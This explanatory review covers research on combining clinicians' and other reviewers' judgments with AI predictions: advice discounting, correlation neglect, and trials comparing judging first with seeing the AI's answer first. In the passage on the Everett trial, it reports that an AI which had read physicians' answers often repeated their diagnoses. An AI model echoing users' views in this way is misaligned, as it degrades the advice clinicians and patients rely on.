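It is unfair to compare the same doctors with a scoring rule on solo accuracy, because the doctors were trying not to send home anyone in danger. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% went on to need urgent treatment, die within 30 days or return to hospital after being sent home. Their decisions matched these outcomes 55% of the time, compared with 79% for a rule that admits everyone who scores above 7. But the doctors admitted 99% of the patients who had a bad outcome, whereas that rule would have admitted 73%. A more cautious rule, which admits everyone who scores above 1, would have admitted 98% of these patients, with an accuracy of 60%.

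The score is much simpler than a modern AI. For example, it doesn't account for blood thinners, which a doctor can ask about and a language model might find in the patient's notes. The test shows that these doctors added information to the score's nine facts, and a hospital that gave a better model more data would have to repeat it. Alur and colleagues also warn that their method doesn't account for decisions that change the outcome. This is less of a problem in this hospital system because specialists, rather than the emergency doctors, usually chose the urgent treatments.

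Matching patients on every input leaves most groups too small to compare. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), Alur, Laine and colleagues sorted 2,893 of the same patients by the nine facts and got 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. When they sorted by the score alone, the groups were large enough to compare, and doctors' decisions still predicted bad outcomes at most levels of the score.

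Matching on the AI's answer shows whether a reviewer can help a hospital's current AI, while matching on the inputs shows whether she could still help a better model built on the same data. A reviewer can pass the first, easier test just because the current AI uses its data badly, and the next version may then make her contribution redundant. Reviewer B would pass both tests as long as the daughter's phone call is not in the patient's record.

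Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, developed a method between these two. They choose a family of models and sort cases into groups within which no model in the family can do much to separate one outcome from another. Inside each group, they fit a line that predicts the truth from the human judgment. They prove that the squared error is then lower than that of any model in the family by at least four times the squared covariance between the human judgment and the truth, apart from a small approximation term. (Covariance measures how strongly two things move together.)

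If half the patients in a group are ill and no model can separate them from the rest, predicting 50% for everyone gives a squared error of 0.25. If a doctor judges half the patients to be ill and is right 60% of the time, using her verdicts lowers the squared error to 0.24. If she is right 80% of the time, it falls to 0.16. Slight expertise therefore adds very little even where the AI's predictions are no better than chance, but the benefit grows quickly as the doctor's accuracy improves.

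The researchers applied the method to diagnosing partly or fully collapsed lungs from chest X-rays. Radiologists were no more accurate than the algorithms on average, but their judgments could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and the method could identify those patients in advance. Radiologists also added a good deal in cases where several models agreed, so agreement among AIs doesn't make a human opinion redundant.

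How much a reviewer adds depends on what the clinic wants from the decision. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure it as

added information = best expected payoff using both judgments − best expected payoff using the AI's answer alone

where the payoff is whatever score the organisation gives to a good or bad decision. To estimate it, they train one model to predict the truth from the AI's answer and another to predict it from both judgments. They then work out the best decision under each model's predictions and compare the payoffs.

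How much credit someone like Reviewer A gets depends on the payoff. Whenever she disagrees with the AI, the AI is certain to be right, so her verdicts give some information about whether it is right. She would get a little credit under a payoff that rewards accurate probabilities, but none under one that counts only correct answers, because she never corrects a wrong answer.

Guo and colleagues applied the measure to chest X-rays, using blood tests for heart problems as the ground truth. Radiologists' reports added information to all five image models tested. The researchers used the full written reports, which preserve more of what a radiologist noticed than a yes-or-no answer would.

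They also analysed existing data from a study in which people tried to spot deepfake videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the information value available from all sources combined, and people's unaided judgments contained about 15%. When people could see the AI's predictions, their final decisions contained only about 30%, less than half as much as the predictions themselves.

A further experiment shows that solo accuracy is also a poor way to choose an AI. Guo and colleagues had 421 people estimate the prices of 12 houses and then revise their estimates after seeing an AI's. They had disguised two features of each house so that people couldn't interpret them. One AI used those features, with some noise added to its data, and another used only the four that people could understand. The two AIs were about equally accurate. When the display highlighted what the AI could add to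 a person's own estimate, people's average error fell by 6.9 percentage points with the AI that used the disguised features and by 5.3 points with the other. But averaged over all the displays, the two reductions differed by only 0.3 points, so an AI's extra information may help little unless people can see where it is.

Most of these tests measure reviewers' solo judgments, so they can miss someone who is good at checking. A person who can't factor 8,051 would fail a test of solo judgments but easily pass one that used their verdicts on the AI's proposed factors. A hospital deciding whether to withhold the AI's answer should therefore test both kinds of judgment, with one group of reviewers working alone and another seeing the answer first. If reviewers add information only after seeing the answer, asking them to judge first wastes their time and produces a verdict that the combiner should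 ignore.

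## How people combine their own view with a better one

A reviewer whose errors are three times as large as the AI's, and unrelated to them, should give her own estimate about a tenth of the weight. People seldom give their own estimates so little. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) studied how much having an opinion interferes with using other people's estimates by comparing people who had an opinion with people who couldn't form one (*Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*).

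In the first study, 67 undergraduates estimated the calories in 20 foods, such as a bowl of cooked rice, and earned a small bonus for each answer within 15% of the true value. About half of them saw the name of the food and wrote down an estimate. They then saw five more estimates, which a computer had picked at random from an earlier survey, and could revise their own. The other students never learned what the food was. They were asked about one serving of "K", for example, and had to answer using six estimates from people who had known its name.

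Students who knew the food missed by 91.2 calories on average before they saw the other estimates and by 76.2 afterwards. Those who didn't know what they were judging missed by 66.0. A plain average of the six estimates would have missed by about 55.

The students who had stated a view left it unchanged in 52.5% of cases. To measure how much information this wasted, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel averaged randomly drawn estimates from the survey. An average of two estimates missed by 74.1 calories, so the students, who had seen six estimates, did slightly worse than someone who averaged two.

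Psychologists call this habit egocentric discounting. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter on the subject, measures it against the weight the advice deserves, which is at least half when the adviser is at least as good as the person being advised, and increases as the adviser gets better. A reviewer who moves 60% of the way to another estimate looks generous if it comes from an equally good reviewer, but she is discounting it heavily if it comes from an AI that deserves 90% of the weight.

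Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel use "blindfolded" for the students who saw all of the advice but didn't know which food the question was about. This is nearly the opposite of blinding reviewers, which means hiding the advice from them. A clinic that copied this setup would give a doctor the AI's diagnosis without letting her see the patient. With advice from only one AI, she could do little except repeat it.

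### Does stating a view make people cling to it?

The second calorie study suggests that stating a view first may not have much effect on how much weight people give it, contrary to the argument against having reviewers judge first. The 89 participants gave no first estimate and saw six estimates straight away, with either the food's name or a letter. Those who knew the name missed by 76.0 calories and those who didn't missed by 66.1, almost exactly as in the first study. People who read the word "orange" probably thought of a number without being asked, then favoured the estimates close to it.

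Two of the groups resemble the two orders of review. In the first study, students who knew the food made their own estimates before seeing advice, as in independent-first review. In the second, students who knew the food saw the advice immediately, as in AI-first review. The first group missed by 76.2 calories and the second by 76.0. The comparison is rough, because these were separate experiments and the first group's own estimate took the place of a sixth adviser's. Still, there is no sign that writing down an estimate did more harm than just having one in mind.

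The third study changed when people could form an opinion. Half of its 92 participants first worked out an answer from five estimates without knowing the food, then learned its name and could revise. They missed by 63.9 calories before learning the name and 66.2 afterwards, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants who knew the name from the start missed by 78.2. The first group changed about 80% of their answers once they knew the food, but their revised answers were still closer to the average of the five estimates than the other group's answers were.

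Software could make a reviewer start from the AI's answer by showing it first, asking for a provisional decision based on it, and only then opening the case. Ordinary AI-first review is less strict, because the reviewer usually sees the case and the answer together and can form their own view while reading. However, the calorie study tested the stricter order with five human advisers rather than one AI. A reviewer who starts from a single AI's answer might never look hard enough to find its mistakes.

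People also misjudged which arrangement helped them. In all three studies, the blindfolded participants were more accurate but less confident. In the third, average confidence rose from 44% to 60% when they learned the food's name, although their answers got no better. A hospital that asks its reviewers which order works best for them may therefore get the wrong answer.

Harvey and Harries (2004) studied a situation closer to that of a person with a strong AI, because the advisers knew more than the judge. People combined the advisers' forecasts less well if they had already made their own forecasts of the same outcomes. They seemed to include their own forecast among those they were supposed to combine. Harvey and Harries concluded that people who know less than their advisers should leave their own forecast out, and should consider not making one.

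This is better evidence for the argument than the calorie studies, and the two results need not conflict. Someone whose job is to merge other people's forecasts can do it without having a view of their own, but it is hard to look at an orange or an X-ray without forming one. If that explains the difference, asking for a judgment first would do the most harm in tasks where the reviewer would otherwise have no opinion. A radiologist who studies the scan will form an impression whether they see the AI's answer before or after.

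There is also some evidence that adjusting a statistical forecast works better than making one's own forecast and then modifying it in light of the statistical one (Harvey, 2005, *Relative Merits of Different Ways of Combining Judgment with Statistical Forecasts*). Harvey adds that adjustments are more likely to succeed when the person is an expert in the field or knows something that the statistical forecast left out. His first recommendation, however, is to average the two forecasts instead of combining them by judgment. Like other advice to average forecasts, this suits forecasters who are about equally accurate, not a reviewer who is much less accurate than the AI.

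### Why people hold on

People can combine estimates sensibly when none of them is their own. In an experiment in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (Soll and Mannes, 2011), participants tended to average other people's estimates but often ignored advice when revising their own. They had received the same feedback about the accuracy of past judgments in both situations.

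In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) put forward a common explanation, that people favour their own opinion because they know the reasons for it but not the reasons for the adviser's. If this is right, a language model that explains its diagnosis should meet less resistance than a scoring tool that only gives a number. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Harvey and Harries found in their second experiment that people gave extra weight to forecasts that were only labelled as theirs. They hadn't made those forecasts, so they had no reasons to remember. Soll and Mannes compared this explanation with the idea that people think they are better judges, and found that neither adequately accounted for the results.

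Another possibility is that people don't like to contradict themselves. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel doubt that this explains their results, because their participants worked alone at a computer, on neutral questions, and earned money for accuracy. They accept that the motive could be powerful when an opinion becomes public. A verdict in a hospital's records is much more public than a calorie estimate in a study, and a doctor may worry about how it will look if she reverses it. The calorie studies may therefore underestimate the effect of recording a judgment in practice.

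Minson, Liberman and Ross (2011), in *Two to Tango*, attribute people's reluctance to yield to others' estimates to "naïve realism", the belief that one sees things as they are and that anyone who disagrees must be biased or mistaken. In one experiment, people who asked their partner about the basis for an estimate yielded more, and gained more accuracy, than people who explained their own. In independent-first review, a written reason can preserve a private fact, like the daughter's phone call, that a verdict alone would omit, but writing out the case for a verdict may also make the reviewer less willing to give it up. A form could ask for facts the AI may not have, rather than a full justification, and then prompt the reviewer to ask about the AI's reasoning.

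### The cost of a self-weight of 0.7

Minson and colleagues put 66 Israeli business students into pairs and asked them to estimate nine statistics, such as a family's monthly spending on food. After seeing their partner's number, students moved 30.4% of the way towards it on average, a self-weight of about 0.7. They were more likely to favour their own number on questions where the two numbers were further apart.

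This did little harm because the partners were roughly equals. The typical error fell from a factor of about 2.4 to about 2.1, almost the same as if each pair had averaged its two numbers.

The same habit adds a lot of error when the AI is much more accurate than the reviewer. Suppose the AI's error variance is 1, the reviewer's is 9, and their errors are unrelated. The error variance of the final estimate is then 9*w*² + (1 − *w*)², where *w* is the self-weight. This is 4.50 at *w* = 0.7, 1.30 at 0.3, and 0.90 at the best weight, 0.1. As before, the reviewer improves on the AI only if her self-weight is below 2/(1 + *k*²), which is 0.2 here.

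| More accurate judge | Self-weight 0.7 | Self-weight 0.3 | Best self-weight | Error variance at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI (variance 1, reviewer 9) | 4.50 | 1.30 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Neither (both 1) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Reviewer (variance 1, AI 9) | 1.30 | 4.50 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

In every row, the better judge working alone has an error variance of 1. The cost of a wrong weight follows a simple rule:

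extra error variance = (self-weight − best self-weight)² × variance of the disagreement

When the reviewer and the AI are equally accurate, a self-weight of 0.7 is 0.2 too high and the disagreement has a variance of 2, so the mistake adds 0.08 to the mean squared error. When the reviewer is much less accurate, the same weight is 0.6 too high and the disagreement has a variance of 10, so the mistake adds 3.60. If people also stick to their own view more when they disagree more, as the students did, the actual increase could be even larger.

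In the last row, the reviewer is a better judge than the AI. Drifting towards the AI is then the more harmful mistake, and an order of review that keeps her self-weight high helps protect her from it. Even 0.7 is too low here, because she would do better by ignoring the AI. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel make a similar point about their own results, which came from judges advised by their peers. They say that suspending judgment may matter less when the judge knows more than the advisers.

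If reviewers give their own view a weight of 0.7 when they judge first and 0.3 when they see the AI first, then with the stronger AI the error variance is 4.50 for judging first and 1.30 for AI-first review. Both orders do worse than the AI alone. The 0.7 comes from the students in pairs, but the 0.3 is only an illustration. The example also assumes that the order changes only this weight, but the main reason to judge first is to keep the reviewer's errors separate from the AI's.

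If seeing the AI first instead raises the error correlation from 0 to 0.3 but leaves the self-weight at 0.70, the error variance rises from 4.50 to 4.88, so judging first is better. But if seeing the AI first also lowers the self-weight below about 0.67, AI-first review is better again. With an accuracy gap this wide, a drop of about 0.03 in self-weight is enough to offset the 0.3 rise in correlation. Judging first therefore keeps a small advantage if order hardly affects self-weight, as the calorie studies weakly suggest, but loses it if order has even a modest effect, as Harvey and Harries's result suggests.

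In a test with another 38 pairs, Minson and colleagues found that showing people the correct answer after each question did little to make them defer more. Pairs who got this feedback moved 27.5% of the way to their partner's estimate, compared with 26.6% for pairs who got none. In *What Information Do Judges Need to Outperform the Simple Average?* (Fischer and Harvey, 1999), a running record of average errors let people combine forecasts better than a plain average would. Such a record spares people from adding up past mistakes, so it may be the better kind of feedback to give reviewers, but it might work less well when one of the forecasts is their own.

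### When people share how sure they are

A person with a fixed self-weight gives their own view the same weight in every case. Two people who discuss a case can do better by giving more weight to whoever is more certain. In 2010, Bahador Bahrami and colleagues proposed a model of pairs who choose between two answers and share only their confidence.

Each person has a noisy impression that points towards one answer. A person's sensitivity, *s*, is the strength of the true signal divided by the noise in their impression. Each reports their impression divided by their own noise, which is a measure of how confident they are, and the pair picks the answer with more confidence behind it. If the two sources of noise are unrelated, adding the reports adds the signals, while the noise grows only by a factor of √2. This gives

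pair's sensitivity = (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2

The pair beats its better member only if the weaker member's sensitivity is more than √2 − 1 (about 0.41) times the stronger member's.

When people share their confidence, the limit in the earlier formulas is *k* = 2.41. This is higher than the 1.73 for plain averaging because a weak judge who admits to being unsure gets less weight. The weaker member's weight is 1/(1 + *k*). At *k* = 2 this is a third, which is below the 40% at which a reviewer starts to do net harm. At *k* = 3 it is a quarter, but the threshold for harm falls to 20%. So a reviewer whose errors are three times as large as the AI's would lower accuracy even if she were completely honest about her doubts.

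If all cases are equally hard, these sensitivities translate into percentages. When the AI is right 90% of the time, a reviewer needs to be right more than about 70% of the time for the pair to do better than the AI alone. With a reviewer who is right 75% of the time, the pair would reach about 92%. If the AI improves to 95%, the reviewer needs to be right just over 75% of the time, so the same reviewer would fall slightly short.

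The model assumes that confidence tracks accuracy, but in people it often doesn't. In the calorie studies, the more accurate group was less confident. If a weak reviewer is overconfident, she has too much influence and the threshold is higher than 0.41.

### Counting shared evidence twice

So far the reviewer's mistake has been to give the AI too little weight. She can also count shared evidence twice, which economists call correlation neglect. For example, if a doctor and an AI both react to the same shadow on an X-ray, the doctor makes this mistake when she treats the AI's judgment as independent confirmation of her own.

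Amin and colleagues work out what this costs when the judgment is a number. In their model, the reviewer and the AI each know some facts from a common pool. *Overlap* is the share of the AI's facts that the reviewer already has. Suppose that the reviewer knows ten equally useful facts and the AI knows 11, nine of which are the same. Suppose also that the base rate, meaning what is usual in such cases, is worth another ten facts. A perfect combiner would have 12 different facts plus the base rate. A reviewer with correlation neglect thinks she has 21 facts, because she counts nine of them twice. Her expected squared error, in units of the error variance of a single fact, is

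1/*T* + 2*S*/*T*²

where *T* is everything she thinks she has, including the base rate (31), and *S* is the number of shared facts (9). The first term would be her error if all the facts were separate, and the second is the penalty for overlap.

If the reviewer's squared error when working alone is 100, the AI's is 95 and a perfect combiner's is 91. A reviewer who double-counts has an error of 102, so she does worse with the AI's help than without it, even though the AI is more accurate than she is. She gives the nine shared facts so much weight that her estimate moves too far from the usual value.

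In this model, an AI always helps such a reviewer if she already has fewer than half of its facts. If she has more than half, the AI helps only if it is good enough to make up for the double-counting.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, adapt the model to yes-or-no decisions and add a second parameter, trust, which scales the weight the reviewer gives the AI's evidence. In the main version, yes and no have equal base rates, so being too sure of the right answer does no harm. A reviewer who neglects correlation completely can still do worse with the AI than alone, but only if the AI is weaker than she is.

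By the paper's formula, a stronger AI can make the team less accurate. One example is a reviewer who is right 76% of the time alone, already knows nine-tenths of what the AI knows, and trusts the AI fully without allowing for that overlap. An AI that is no better than a coin toss leaves her accuracy at 76%. An AI that is right 65% of the time lowers it to 75.1%, because it gives her few new facts and she counts the old ones twice. Her accuracy returns to 76% only when the AI's accuracy reaches about 74%, and further improvements in the AI then help her.

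The loss in this example is less than one percentage point and comes from an AI that is worse than the reviewer, so it is a reason for caution about weak, redundant tools. With a strong AI, the team's accuracy usually rises as the AI improves, but more slowly than the AI's own. If the same reviewer already knows half of what the AI knows, the AI alone becomes more accurate than the team once it is right about 82% of the time. A team that combined the two views perfectly would always be at least as accurate as the AI.

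When a reviewer trusts the AI less, a weak AI whose information overlaps with hers does less harm, because she gives less weight to the facts she counts twice. But her distrust also means that, as the AI improves, it becomes more accurate than the team sooner.

Kong and colleagues then estimated both habits from ChatBench, an online study in which people answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning. The study used independent-first review. Participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the response of either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a smaller model from Meta, and then gave a final answer. The analysis covers 2,199 answers by 315 people.

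People were right 61.2% of the time alone and 82.4% with the AI's help, even though they gave the AI's evidence only about 28% of the weight it deserved. The weight applies to the logarithm of the odds, so evidence that should have moved someone from even odds to 16 to 1 moved them only to about 2 to 1. The data did not fit complete correlation neglect, in which people ignore any overlap between the AI's evidence and their own, although the study couldn't determine how aware of the overlap people were. They had little evidence to double-count, because the estimated overlap was about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. It was highest in maths, at around 20%.

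With so little overlap, distrust matters far more than double-counting. In the earlier example, the reviewer is right 76% of the time alone. If she neglects correlation and the overlap is 7%, then according to the formula, the AI alone would outperform the team only above about 98% accuracy, provided she gave its evidence full weight. If she trusted the AI only as much as the ChatBench participants did, that threshold would fall to about 84%.

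GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time, while people who judged first and then saw its response were right 85.1% of the time. When they disagreed with it, they followed it in 70% of cases. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the person's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. The rule followed GPT-4o in about 92% of disagreements and was right 87.7% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o alone. The analysis included only people who judged first, so it can't show whether people would have trusted GPT-4o more if they had seen its answer at the start.

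With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the people it replaced. Llama alone was right 78.7% of the time and its users 79.5%, which is not a significant difference. The rule used only how sure the person was and how often Llama got the question right. The people could also read what Llama had written, and Kong and colleagues think this helped them judge when its reasoning was bad.

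## Experiments that compare judging first with seeing the AI first

ChatBench and the clinical data sets that Campagner and colleagues collected cover only people who judged first. To find out whether the order matters, researchers have to assign some people to judge first and others to see the AI first. Only a few experiments have done this. Most are small, and their results differ on which order leads to more accurate decisions.

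### The trial with 70 physicians

The trial by Everett and colleagues comes closest to testing the argument on a language model. Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85%, while those who judged first scored 82%, a difference of three points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6, p = 0.22). This result is compatible with a small advantage for judging first or a fairly large one for seeing the AI first. A large advantage for judging first is unlikely, at least with these cases and this software.

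Two physicians graded each set of answers out of 19 points without knowing which group it came from. Fifteen points were for plausible diagnoses and the evidence for and against each, and the groups' scores on these differed by less than half a percentage point. The other four were for the final diagnosis and next steps, and the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on them (p = 0.026), or about a third of a point.

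The 8.9-point difference is in the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the main comparison. It was one of several secondary comparisons, and making several raises the chance of finding a "significant" difference by luck. The main comparison also allowed for some physicians being better than others, while this one was a simple t-test on individual cases. Each physician completed about four cases, and answers from the same person tend to resemble each other, so counting them as separate evidence makes the result look more certain than it is.

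The paper gives two scores for the AI alone: an average of 87% in the results, and 90% in the abstract, which is probably the median of 89.5% mentioned in the discussion, rounded up. The 87% is the right figure to compare with the other averages, but it comes from only 30 AI answers, five for each of the six cases. It also involves some guesswork, because the AI suggested seven next steps without ranking them and the graders counted the first three.

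Physicians who answered first were quite willing to change their minds. On the four points for final diagnosis and next steps, their score rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. They already had full marks in 61 cases. Fourteen of the 43 physicians never asked the AI a follow-up question, but all fourteen still changed something. It is therefore unclear whether this group finished behind because its members clung to their first answers.

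These physicians may instead have received worse advice, because the AI had read their answers and often repeated them. All of a physician's diagnoses appeared in 48% of the AI's analyses when it had seen them and in 3% when it hadn't. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. These percentages come from only 29 sampled cases in each group.

It isn't clear how much this reduced accuracy. The AI listed five diagnoses and the physicians only three, so it could repeat all of a physician's ideas and still have room for the right one. The 87% comes only from analyses in the AI-first group, and the trial gives no matching score for the other group. If the AI's advice did get worse, as it did on average for the models Lopez and colleagues tested, the comparison was unfair to independent-first review, because that approach doesn't require showing the AI what the physician wrote.

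The two groups also differed in other ways. Independent-first physicians were supposed to get a table that compared their answers with the AI's and criticised each diagnosis, though the AI left it out in 10% of cases. AI-first physicians got the table only if they asked for it. Six physicians, all in the independent-first group, didn't follow the instructions in every case, and some pasted in only the patient's details. Everett and colleagues rightly kept them in the main analysis, but the group's results therefore don't come purely from the intended design.

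Judging first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for AI-first review. That difference was not significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers left out the six physicians.

The trial also gave physicians little chance to add information, because they and the AI worked from the same written case. The physicians could not examine the patient or learn from a relative that he had stopped taking his pills. Everett and colleagues note that language models learn partly from texts in this format, which may also have helped the AI perform better than it would in a clinic. They describe their results as "hypothesis-generating rather than confirmatory".

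### Earlier comparisons

Some earlier experiments used members of the public. According to Fogliato and colleagues, Green and Chen found that asking people for their own prediction before showing them an algorithm's improved accuracy slightly. Fogliato had also run a similar experiment with different colleagues and found no difference between the two orders. Fogliato and colleagues ran their 2022 study to find out whether experts doing their usual work would behave differently.

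In that study, 11 AI-first and eight independent-first veterinary radiologists read the same 40 X-rays. The AI-first readers were 91% accurate overall and the independent-first readers 90%, but overall accuracy is a poor measure for this task. Only 91 of the 1,320 possible findings were present, according to the majority view of the radiologists who had labelled the images earlier, so a reader who marked nothing would have been 93% accurate, better than either group. The AI was more accurate than the readers, at 94%, because it wrongly marked fewer of the absent findings, 6% compared with 8% for AI-first readers and 9% for independent-first readers. It missed 18% of the findings that were present, slightly more than either group.

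The study's best evidence about order is how readers responded to a red triangle, which the software put beside any finding that the AI rated at 60% or higher. A finding rated 61% is hardly more likely to be present than one rated 59%, so if readers mark it much more often, the triangle has probably influenced them. At the 60% threshold, the rate at which readers marked findings jumped by 24 percentage points in the AI-first group and 11 points in the independent-first group (p < 0.01). Independent-first readers had made nearly all their decisions before any triangle appeared, so much of their 11-point jump must have another cause. The 13-point difference between the groups is therefore a better estimate of the triangle's influence than the full 24-point jump.

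Most of this influence was on findings that didn't need immediate care. When the AI flagged one of these, AI-first readers marked it 76% of the time and independent-first readers 65%. For urgent findings, the rates were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that readers may have put more effort into the urgent findings. They ran this analysis only after seeing the main results, so the result needs to be replicated.

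*Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which doctors read scans with a simulated AI. In the first, 12 Italian radiologists looked for abnormalities in 240 knee scans. They judged half of the scans before seeing the AI's answer and saw the AI's answer first for the other half. The AI was right 80% of the time. Unaided, the less expert radiologists were right on 77% of scans and the more expert ones on 81%. For half of the scans in each order, the AI's answer came with a heat map of the areas it had supposedly found most relevant.

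In the second experiment, 44 cardiology residents and specialists diagnosed 20 heart tracings with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Twenty-one of the readers judged first, and 23 saw the AI's answer first. Without the AI, the residents were right 45% of the time and the specialists 66%. Everyone later saw a written explanation of the AI's answer and could revise again. The table shows accuracy after seeing the AI's answer, with the less expert readers' figure first.

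| Task | Independent-first | AI-first |
|---|---|---|
| Knee scans, no heat map | 84%, 85% | 81%, 85% |
| Knee scans, heat map | 73%, 80% | 83%, 86% |
| Heart tracings, before the explanation | 63%, 68% | 83%, 82% |
| Heart tracings, after the explanation | 67%, 69% | 82%, 82% |

Across all the knee scans, AI-first review was significantly more accurate than independent-first review (p = 0.033). The table shows that this advantage came entirely from the scans with heat maps, on which independent-first readers did worse than with no help. Without heat maps, judging first was at least as good. The study had too few radiologists for the individual comparisons to reach significance, so the pattern may be due to chance. But if seeing the AI first helped in general, it should also have helped on the scans without heat maps.

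Order had by far its largest effect in the experiment with heart tracings (p < 0.001). Independent-first readers finished just below the 70% they would have scored by copying the AI, while AI-first readers finished well above it. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that doctors who had committed to a diagnosis resisted the AI when it contradicted them, even when it was right, as the argument against judging first predicts. *The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 experienced rehabilitation doctors, similarly suggests that advice given after a doctor has judged makes any contradiction more noticeable and can threaten a senior expert's professional identity.

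The AI-first result is so good that it is hard to explain. To reach 83% with an AI that is wrong on 30% of cases, the residents must have been right on at least 43% of its mistakes, even if they never rejected a correct answer. Yet residents working alone were right on only 45% of all the tracings. The independent-first readers could also check the AI's diagnoses and gained far less, so the result is probably not just due to a diagnosis being easier to check than to think of. The AI-first group may have been better at reading tracings to begin with, but nobody measured its members' accuracy without the AI. The experiment used only 20 tracings and two separate groups, so it needs repeating before anyone redesigns a clinic around it.

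Despite their results, Cabitza and colleagues recommend independent-first review when a hospital starts using an AI and at intervals afterwards. It lets the hospital see whether its doctors are losing skill and whether the AI's advice is improving their decisions.

### When the AI is wrong

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, examined the effect of wrong AI answers more closely. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three crimes and rated the probability that the defendant was guilty as low, medium or high. The statements in each case pointed to either guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI gave the right assessment in the first two cases and the opposite of the right one in the third.

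One group judged each case and then saw the AI's assessment, which they could confirm or change. The other group saw the assessment first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. In the third case, where the AI's assessment was wrong, 66.2% of the people who judged first were correct, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the assessment first.

This large difference compares a solo judgment with one made after seeing the AI's answer, so it measures the harm that a wrong answer does. To find out whether judging first protects the final decision, we need to compare the two groups' decisions after both had seen the AI's assessment. By then, the independent-first group had lost most of its advantage. 43.2% of that group and 34.2% of the AI-first group were right, which is not a significant difference.

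Only ten of the 74 people in the independent-first group accepted the AI's wrong assessment, and 32 gave the right rating. The other 32 must therefore have chosen "medium", which counted as wrong. They seem to have compromised between their own view and the AI's, like the students who moved partway towards their partner's estimate.

The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, three of which the AI got wrong. People rated each defendant from 0 (innocent) to 100 (guilty). Wrong AI assessments again shifted people's ratings towards the AI's answer. When the statements pointed to innocence, people who had seen the AI call the defendant guilty gave an average rating of 28, compared with 18 for people who hadn't. When the statements pointed to guilt, people who had seen the AI call the defendant innocent gave an average rating of 71, compared with 80 for people who hadn't. Judging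 first again didn't protect people from the AI's errors when they made decisions with its assessment in front of them. Only 31.3% of the independent-first group and 29.5% of the AI-first group were right in all three cases the AI got wrong. In the calorie studies, too, stating an estimate first made almost no difference to people's final accuracy.

In the first experiment, correct AI assessments helped the participants who saw them before judging. In this group, 63.2% judged correctly in both of the cases the AI got right, compared with 35.1% of the group that judged first. In the second experiment, seeing a correct assessment moved the average rating only two to four points closer to the truth. Agudo and colleagues conclude that the benefit disappeared, because neither shift was significant on its own. But the two shifts were significant when tested together (p = 0.022), so a small benefit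 probably remained.

### Whether people simply accept a visible answer

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) suggests that radiologists who see an AI's marks on a mammogram first don't always stop judging and just approve them, which is one worry about AI-first review. The study used images from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists served as second readers. They saw a first reader's marks, could accept, remove or add to them, and made the final decision. The first reader was either the AI or one of five other radiologists, and the second readers knew which in half of the cases.

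Every second reader saw the first reading before judging, so the study doesn't compare the two orders. It also reverses the usual accuracy gap. The AI alone was right about 74.0% of breasts, and the radiologists who acted as first readers were right about 84.5%. (The abstract gives 80.8% for the AI, but in the results this is the accuracy of the final decisions after an AI first reading.)

Second readers raised accuracy from 74.0% to 80.8% when the AI had read first, and from 84.5% to 85.0% when a radiologist had. They agreed with the AI on about 80% of readings and with other radiologists on about 93%. These figures imply that they corrected roughly half of the AI's mistakes but only a quarter of the radiologists'. Sossavi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a statistical model that adjusts for the correctness of the first reading. In that model, the odds of a correct final decision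 were about twice as high when the AI had read first.

They interpret this as greater scrutiny of the AI, but some of its mistakes may have been easier to spot. Second readers rejected 63% of its false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits and only 21% of those about benign lumps. Better evidence of scrutiny is that second readers corrected a mistake in 19.1% of cases when they knew who had made the first reading and 13.6% when they didn't (p = 0.029).

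Scepticism also led second readers to dismiss cancers that the AI had correctly marked. They did this in 13 readings, but never dismissed a cancer that a radiologist had marked.

These radiologists resisted wrong answers far better than those in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, perhaps because the researchers had prepared them with a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes rather than a run of correct suggestions. They may also have been more alert than in ordinary screening because so many of the women had cancer. Seeing the AI's answer need not make a reviewer accept it automatically, but these radiologists still failed to correct half of its mistakes. If the AI had been more accurate than the radiologists, the same scepticism would have led them to reject more correct answers.

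### Evidence from newer models

Everett and colleagues recruited their physicians in December 2024 and January 2025, and AI has improved a lot since then. More recent medical trials mostly test whether AI helps, not when people should see its answer. The *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* compared 53 participants who had an AI's help with 44 who had none. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 radiology experiment, compared several ways of presenting a model's advice with no advice. A standard answer raised physicians' accuracy by 5.0 percentage points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was significant. Neither study compared judging before seeing the AI's answer with judging after seeing it.

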